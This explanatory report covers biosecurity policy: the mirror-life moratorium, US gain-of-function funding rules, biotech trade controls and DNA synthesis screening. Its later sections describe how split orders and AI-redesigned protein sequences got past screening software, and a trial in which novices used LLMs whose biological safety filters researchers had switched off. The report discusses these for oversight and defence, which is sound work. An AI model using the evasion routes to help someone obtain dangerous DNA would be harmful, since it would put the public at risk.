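Some of the scientists who later warned against mirror life had wanted to make it themselves. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ideas to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation then funded a group that included Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, to design mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives the grant as $4 million, while *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse) gives it as $3 million. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at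 the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but hardly anyone had followed it up.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the risks of mirror life after 2019, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks. In 2022 he shared his worries with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find the mistake, and none of them could. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, since the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He became worried when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, because an immune system that fails to detect an infection may never make antibodies.

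These changes of mind are some evidence of the danger, because several of the scientists were giving up work they had hoped to do. But they all judged the same chain of reasoning, and none could test it on the organism itself.

### From warning to policy

The authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to define "red lines".

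Funders have acted faster than governments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for work towards a mirror organism. A US policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research also bars federal money for such work. Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. Ireland reports that projects in the field have shrunk or ended, and that the scientists who issued the warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria.

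Much of the money behind the warning has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which paid for Esvelt's research and helps pay for the Fund. The Fund in turn asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, asks whose worldview is setting the agenda. The shared funding is a good reason for laboratories with other funding to test the key claims, though it does not make the immunology wrong.

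### The case against a broad ban

The critics mostly accept that nobody should make a mirror bacterium now. They object to the alarm, or to restrictions on research that could lead to one. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says that the organism is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. According to Zhu (2025), scientists still disagree about how soon anyone could build one and which research to restrict. Most estimates range from ten to thirty years. George Church of Harvard, who signed the warning, told an interviewer that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

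Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts the danger. He said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that he expected mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones, and he questioned the value of warning about them so early. Other sceptics point out that glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

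The dispute is sharpest over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and nobody has yet built a mirror version. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to go on, because a mirror ribosome might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and he sees a large gap between such a tool and an organism. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of the September 2025 workshop, reports that Ellington also suggested the ribosome might be a red line, although he and Adamala agree on little about the danger.

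In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj and Isaacs, two signatories of the warning, want a more nuanced debate than one about a ban, with set points at which scientists decide whether to take the next step. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a workshop poll in which 31% opposed prohibition and 27% supported it, but 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

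### An early halt and a late one

Berg's colleagues paused experiments that laboratories could already do, so they could test weakened bacteria, measure the risk and relax the rules within a few years. The halt on mirror life began before anyone could make the organism. This made it easier to start, because hardly any company or career depended on the work, but it also makes it harder to end. Berg's letter led to a meeting on a set date, while the halt on mirror life lasts until someone produces compelling evidence of safety, and the most direct evidence would require building the organism.

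Recombinant DNA also had more to offer than mirror bacteria do. It became a general-purpose tool that produced insulin, vaccines and much of modern biology, so a permanent ban would have meant giving up a great deal. Mirror bacteria might be a convenient way to make mirror molecules, but chemists can already make many of these by other means. As a weapon, mirror bacteria would be useless to most governments, since they could infect the attacker's own people and crops. A state therefore gives up little by agreeing not to make them. More would be lost if funders became nervous about everything with "mirror" in its name and stopped paying for drugs made from mirror molecules, or if a rule against mirror ribosomes blocked a better way of making those drugs.

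Esvelt argues that no small economic gain is worth a risk to humanity's entire future. By itself, this argument would justify banning almost any research for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. It is more persuasive for mirror bacteria because they offer so little and the suspected harm would be irreversible. It is much weaker against mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

The absence of a disaster will not show that the halt was right, because no disaster would happen if the fears were mistaken either. Better evidence could come from experiments that do not involve making any part of a living mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has run computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It also wants laboratories to test whether immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules. A strong response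 would remove much of the reason for the halt. If the response were weak, that would support the warning about infection, but ecologists would still need to find out whether mirror bacteria could find enough food to spread.

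## Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Scientists themselves started the halts on recombinant DNA and mirror life research, but the main control on experiments that make existing pathogens more dangerous has been the conditions on research grants.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it, such as making bacteria produce insulin, is uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Virologists do these mainly to learn how the pathogen might change in nature. Like mirror bacteria, a germ that could start a pandemic would be little use to most governments as a weapon. The bigger worries are accidents and small groups copying published experiments. The work needs secure laboratories and scarce specialists, so its funders, usually NIH in the United States, have a good deal of power over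 it.

### A list of seven experiments

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally created an unusually deadly form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. It killed even many vaccinated mice. The scientists had wanted a virus that would control pests by making mice infertile, so a check on their motives would have found nothing wrong.

The National Academies' 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism judged experiments by what they might produce. It listed seven kinds that need review before they start, namely those that would:

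- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or make a harmless microbe cause disease
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon

The government responded by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board had no authority to stop experiments, and until 2012 no general federal rule required anyone to screen research for these effects.

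### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams found that modified H5N1 viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Their results suggested that H5N1 could evolve to cause a human pandemic, which some virologists had doubted. The ferrets that caught the modified viruses through the air did not die.

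In December 2011 the advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the teams' conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to such experiments. Officials could not find a workable way to send the full papers only to scientists who needed them, and a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured complete publication. In March the board considered revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

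Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. The Netherlands treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export of technology under the European Union's 2009 dual-use regulation, which covered knowledge about making certain pathogens. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

Erasmus then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed the licence. The regulation exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that neither exemption applied, because the research had a practical aim and the paper contained new findings. An appeal court set this judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. Kawaoka needed no licence, because American export rules exempt research that scientists are free to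 publish.

By the time anyone objected, the experiments were over, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and journal reviewers had copies of both papers. The US government therefore began to examine such work earlier, when scientists applied for funding.

### From review to pause and back

In March 2012 the government told its agencies to check their projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven effects, most of them from the 2004 list. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents from February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause. One added a special review of grants for research that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.

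Accidents in government laboratories soon led to stricter measures. In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent colleagues anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead, putting dozens of staff at risk. Another CDC laboratory had shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

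None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to trust that even the best laboratories would contain a more dangerous virus. In October 2014 the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or harmful. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a new review framework. Under it, a departmental panel would examine proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NIH had referred only four projects to the panel by July 2025. Researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable,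 and the fourth was not funded.

The panel may still have had some effect, since researchers could avoid review by dropping the risky part of a proposal. But the definition was narrow, and NIH itself decided which projects to refer. It had already made similar decisions during the pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2016. The campaign group says the committee relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. Whatever the origin of Covid-19, NIH was both funding the research and judging whether it was too dangerous.

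The pandemic also showed that the definition was too narrow, because it focused on highly lethal pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that Covid kills a small share of those it infects but is so contagious that it devastated the world. The advisory board therefore proposed reviewing more pathogens, including less lethal ones.

The Biden administration's May 2024 policy combined the separate rules and covered more experiments. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it was still narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

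### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

The White House was supposed to produce that policy within 120 days but took more than fourteen months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline.

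NIH suspended 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis can be deadly, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so specialists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly.

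### The ban of July 2026

The new rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and announced by NIH on 28 July. They ban federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
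- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, as American scientists did with the 1918 influenza virus in 2005

These are almost exactly the effects that triggered a review in 2012, when the rules covered only 15 pathogens and toxins. The same effects can now disqualify work on any biological agent from funding.

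The policy creates a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that could lead to one of these outcomes but is not expected to. An agency may fund such work only after a single independent board has reviewed it. The board includes specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The board normally has 90 days to review a project, or 30 in urgent cases. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, defended the change by saying that funding agencies would no longer assess their own projects.

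Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. If prohibited work arises unexpectedly, the scientists must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules may lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. A false declaration could also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

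The restrictions on foreign work are broader. They end federal funding for all life-science research in countries of concern, and for work outside the United States by listed institutions or people, even if the experiments are harmless. Before funding risky research in other countries with weak oversight, an agency must assess the threat and the laboratory's safeguards.

Agencies had 90 days to create the board and 120 days to issue guidance, while universities have 180 days to set up their own review committees. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* therefore gave mid-November as the policy's expected start. There was little sign by then that NIH was applying it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy under future changes and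 included no NIH guidance for it.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that suspended projects cannot resume until both the guidance and the board are in place, so the delay prolongs their suspension. By mid-November, some had been idle for about 17 months, although the new board might find them acceptable.

### Why supporters of regulation also object

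The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are so broad that shutting down the research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease. The policy does allow work on essential medical products, but a researcher may not know whether an early experiment will be allowed.

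A harsher critic, the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government wants to "put a chill" on infectious disease research, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). She also points out that scientists often do an experiment because they cannot predict the result. With a possible five-year loss of funding, a university lawyer might advise against anything doubtful.

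Lipsitch's objection carries more weight because he had cautiously supported the 2025 order. He thinks agencies could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports his complaint. It defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts judge non-trivial, but it doesn't specify how much more likely an outcome must be to count as a "substantial risk". The policy is also unclear about how to weigh benefits, because it presents the banned research as not worth its risks but includes a footnote instructing reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm.

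*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's ASPR, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with a single clear standard and is not meant to impede ordinary research. A single standard is an improvement, but its clarity will depend on the missing guidance.

### How likely is an escape?

The case for a ban depends heavily on the chance of an accident. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a public health specialist, estimated it for a laboratory working with a highly transmissible flu virus:

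chance of a pandemic per year = chance of an infection in the laboratory × chance that the infection spreads widely

Records from American high-security laboratories suggested that each had about a 0.2% chance of an infection per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%, which gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have about a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic, which could kill millions.

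Fouchier replied that average records were a poor guide to his own laboratory, where staff had vaccinations, antiviral drugs and several layers of physical protection. He multiplied the chances that each safeguard would fail and estimated less than one pandemic in a billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000.

Fouchier was right that a specialised laboratory can be much safer than average. But his result assumes that safeguards fail independently, and one careless decision can defeat several at once, as when the anthrax laboratory sent live bacteria to people who had no reason to protect themselves. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also weak, because it relied on only four infections with other pathogens, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. Neither calculation justifies much confidence, though Fouchier's extremely low figure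 seems less believable.

GAO's auditors found no outbreak or illness that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts they interviewed thought such research had caused Covid-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but a natural origin was also plausible. The 1977 influenza pandemic is better evidence that research can start one. Its virus closely resembled strains from around 1950, so many virologists suspect that it came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, but nobody had made the virus more dangerous.

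### What the experiments have contributed

Supporters have a good case that the research produces knowledge. The ferret studies identified types of mutation that could help H5N1 spread between mammals, so health agencies can look for them in wild strains. Such monitoring has become more useful since the virus spread to American dairy cattle. GAO counted 41 human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025. A 2015 study of a modified coronavirus also added evidence that viruses from bats might infect people directly.

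The benefit to vaccines is much less certain. Four of GAO's eight experts said such research had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and the other four disagreed. One supporter said it had helped scientists test Covid-19 vaccines quickly. A critic said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous laboratory strain will ever appear there.

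Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Critics in GAO's review wanted a direct path from an experiment to an approved product, which few kinds of basic research could show. Supporters counted any contribution to understanding a disease, which makes the benefit almost impossible to disprove. A fairer test is whether a safer experiment could have answered the same question. For two of the four projects referred under the 2017 framework, the reviewers found no feasible alternative with less risk. This suggests that a complete ban would lose some knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is worth the risk.

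### What funding rules cannot reach

The United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins. Outside that program, federal rules generally do not apply to privately funded research.

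In 2022, Boston University's work on a modified coronavirus caused an outcry. University officials said the study fell outside the review rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must now look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all its laboratories and report privately funded cases every year, but it does not have to stop them. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report, although the government "strongly" encourages it to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect future funding. According to the policy, a ban that applied to everyone would require a new law. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress,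 would establish a review board in law, but that board would also deal with federal funding.

The policy also has clear limits abroad. Fouchier's laboratory was in Rotterdam, but its NIH grant gave the US government some influence over its work. Ending funding for a foreign laboratory removes American responsibility for its experiments, but it also gives up that influence. Another government willing to pay for the same experiments can continue them under its own rules. The policy encourages other countries to stop such work, but it includes no agreement with them and no way to check whether they have stopped.

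The policy also deliberately leaves a gap for computer-based design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration will monitor biological research that uses AI instead of refusing to fund it. Federally funded scientists may design a new biological agent on a computer, but they need a review before trying to make one that might be dangerous. Someone without a federal grant faces no such review, so the remaining obstacles are laboratory skill and suppliers who screen DNA orders.

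## Biotechnology supply: national competition and the screening of DNA orders

Drug companies and research laboratories buy much of what they need from specialist firms that make DNA to order, run experiments under contract and manufacture finished medicines. A government can stop these firms from serving a rival country's customers. The firms can also refuse to sell DNA to someone who wants it for a weapon, so the trade is a convenient place for safety controls.

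### China's share of the drug industry

The United States could lose its lead in biotechnology to China within three years unless it acts quickly, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). Congress set up the commission, and Senator Todd Young chaired it. AFCEA's *Biotechnology Commission Recommends Rapid Research and Development Investment* quotes the commission's warning that China is "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" after treating the field as a strategic priority for 20 years. The commission asked for a national coordination office and at least $15 billion over five years. According to the National Law Review, it also aimed to outrun China and slow it down in the "biotechnology race".

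China used to be known mainly for cheap ingredients and copies of Western drugs. But by Bloomberg's count, more than 1,250 new drugs entered development there in 2024, compared with about 1,440 in the United States. American companies also hire Chinese contractors for research and manufacturing. In a 2024 survey of 124 biotechnology companies by BIO, the industry's main trade group, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer.

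The count of new drugs exaggerates China's position somewhat, because most drugs that enter development fail and many of the Chinese ones resemble existing treatments. The BIO survey is better evidence of dependence on China. Companies said they might need up to eight years to change manufacturers, though they also hoped Congress would give them plenty of time.

### How dependence becomes leverage

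Replacing a drug manufacturer takes a long time because regulators approve a medicine together with the factory and process that make it. A company that moves production must equip the new plant, make trial batches and show the regulator that the product is the same. If a Chinese contractor stopped deliveries, patients could run out of the medicine long before another factory was ready.

Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic applies to reliance on Chinese contractors as it does to reliance on foreign oil. The recipe for a drug is often public, so the scarce resource is approved manufacturing capacity with experienced staff. China could exploit this dependence without a complete embargo. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some rare earth magnets, and within weeks several car plants in other countries had to pause production.

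China would find it harder to use its drug contractors as leverage than its magnet exports. WuXi AppTec, one of the largest contractors, earned about two thirds of its 2024 revenue from American customers, so an embargo would badly damage the company. Customers would also move their business elsewhere afterwards, so China could hardly make the same threat again. It would probably use this leverage only in a serious crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, in which it had already accepted large economic losses.

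### Doubts about the race

Unlike a race, national competition in biotechnology has no obvious finishing line. If a Chinese company invents a better cancer drug, American patients can take it and American companies can license it. Large Western drugmakers already buy many promising compounds from China. American firms lose sales and some of their researchers lose jobs, but the country gains a treatment. The comparison with a race fits manufacturing capacity and military uses of biology better, because one country's gain there can be another's loss.

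Some of the American decline has domestic causes. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to leading universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs. Restrictions on Chinese companies cannot make up for those losses, and may add to them because small American companies use Chinese contractors to test drugs they could not otherwise afford to test.

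### BIOSECURE and the laboratory instruments

Congress acted on this dependence in December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) explains that the Act bars federal agencies from contracting with any company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract. A drugmaker could therefore lose government sales of a drug if it made that drug with a listed contractor, but could keep using the contractor for other business.

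The 2024 version of the bill named five Chinese companies: WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics, BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics. According to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026), the final Act names none. It covers biotechnology firms that the Pentagon has put on its list of Chinese military companies, which already included BGI and MGI but neither of the WuXi companies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget can add others that a foreign adversary controls or influences and that threaten national security, for example through their access to sensitive biological data.

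The ban will take effect slowly. The first list is due by 18 December 2026. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), the budget office then has 180 days to issue guidance, officials have another year to change the federal purchasing rules, and the ban on companies from the Pentagon's list begins 60 days later. If each step takes all the time allowed, that ban will begin in August 2028, after the commission's three years have ended.

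The law had some effect before it passed. WuXi AppTec agreed in December 2024 to sell its American and British cell and gene therapy business, although its total revenue still grew in 2025. A slow ban lets drugmakers switch factories without causing shortages, but it also gives Chinese suppliers time to find other customers.

The United States has also restricted what China can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, requires export licences for advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and for mass spectrometers designed to analyse whole proteins. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) quotes the Bureau's explanation that these instruments are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological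 datasets". The Bureau feared that other countries would use such data for military advantage, particularly in combination with AI.

Flow cytometers are much less closely tied to dangerous uses than AI chips are. Hospitals and cancer researchers use them every day, and laboratories can share the data the instruments produce. A Chinese laboratory may also find a European, Japanese or Chinese instrument that does nearly the same job.

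China has used similar measures against Illumina, the leading American maker of gene sequencers. It put the company on its "unreliable entity" list in February 2025 and barred it from exporting sequencers to China in March, then lifted the export ban that November during a trade truce. Both measures coincided with new American tariffs, so China was probably responding to the tariffs as much as to the biotechnology rules. China could withstand the ban because MGI also makes sequencers. China also restricts foreign access to its people's genetic samples and data, which are harder to replace than sequencers.

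### What happens to an order for DNA

Anyone who designs a gene on a computer still needs physical DNA to use it. Most laboratories order it online from a company that synthesises the sequence and posts it to them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call this step the key chokepoint, because the supplier turns information into material. A careful supplier handles an order as follows:

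- Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the protein that the DNA would produce, and flags close matches.
- A specialist reviews each flagged order. Many turn out to be harmless, since dangerous microbes share a lot of ordinary genes with their relatives.
- The supplier checks whether the customer and institution are genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense.
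- The supplier then fills or refuses the order, reports it to the authorities if it still looks suspicious, and keeps a record.

A match can come from a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine researcher who needs DNA from pathogens. Checking the customer allows the supplier to fill these orders.

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders on their own initiative. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a British newspaper bought a short piece of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly checked the buyer. Leading companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers.

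### Where screening fails

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The number that screen is probably higher, because a company may screen without publishing the fact. A criminal could use a complete public register to choose which suppliers to try, so Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want to preserve some uncertainty about who would let an order through. Their foundation, Sentinel Bio, aims to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

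Even suppliers that screen orders can miss a customer who divides an order among several companies, because each company sees only its own part. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus's genome. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. The pieces were not a working virus, and assembling one takes considerable skill, but the test is strong evidence that membership of a voluntary scheme was not enough to prevent such shipments.

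Suppliers could catch more split orders by comparing records, but they would have to share confidential information with competitors, some of them in rival countries. Suppliers that screen orders may also lose business to those that don't, which can deliver faster and charge less.

Benchtop synthesisers add to the problem because they make DNA in the customer's laboratory, and no outside company sees the sequence unless the machine sends it to one for checking. Gigi Gronvall points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

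### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States made screening a condition of federal research money in a 2024 framework, and President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years.

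The biggest improvement is in testing. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers only declared that they complied. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening software and try to get dangerous orders past both the software and the suppliers. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. The penalties resemble those in the July rules on dangerous research.

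王 reports that several scientists welcome the policy but criticize parts of it. Kevin Esvelt, who had earlier warned about mirror life, finds some important wording vague and still worries about split orders. Gronvall notes that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, and that manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these machines but do not have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

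| Place | Rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding and on suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | None yet; would bind all suppliers in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
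| China | No national screening rule | Large companies such as BGI and Tsingke follow the consortium's voluntary standards |

The American policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

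Bills in both houses of Congress would require screening across the whole American market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since most of the large ones already pay for screening and a law would make their competitors pay too.

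An American law would also affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that a law covering all sales to them could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers. A supplier that sells only in its own region would not have this incentive to comply.

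### Redesigned proteins and the screening software

Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats. AI can design a protein with a very different sequence that may still do the same thing, and Microsoft researchers wanted to know whether the software would recognise it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs. Thousands got through, and the weakest program flagged fewer than a quarter of the sequences.

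Before publishing, the team alerted the software's developers and worked with them on repairs. In a second test, the repaired programs caught 97% of the designs that the researchers considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. The overall rate was lower, because that figure excludes designs that seemed unlikely to work.

The researchers did not make the proteins for this test but used computer predictions of which versions would keep their harmful function, so some of the 3% that the software missed might not have worked. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some proteins redesigned in this way. A toxic protein is also much less dangerous than a virus that can spread. The study shows that the software had a weakness and that its developers could fix most of it within months. It leaves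 open how well the software would perform against the next generation of design tools, and Zakaria and colleagues report that fragments of redesigned sequences remain hard to detect.

The team also published its general findings but left the sensitive data with a non-profit biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them. Officials had failed to find a way to restrict access like this during the bird flu dispute of 2012.

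NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype for marking AI-designed proteins with a hidden signature that a DNA supplier could recognise. This could help honest scientists get their orders approved faster, but it would not stop someone who used a design tool without the signature.

### A trial with 153 novices

Many AI models do well on written tests about laboratory work, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using such models helps beginners do the work itself. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers had the models'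 biological safety filters switched off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

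| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate that the researchers had expected for the central tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

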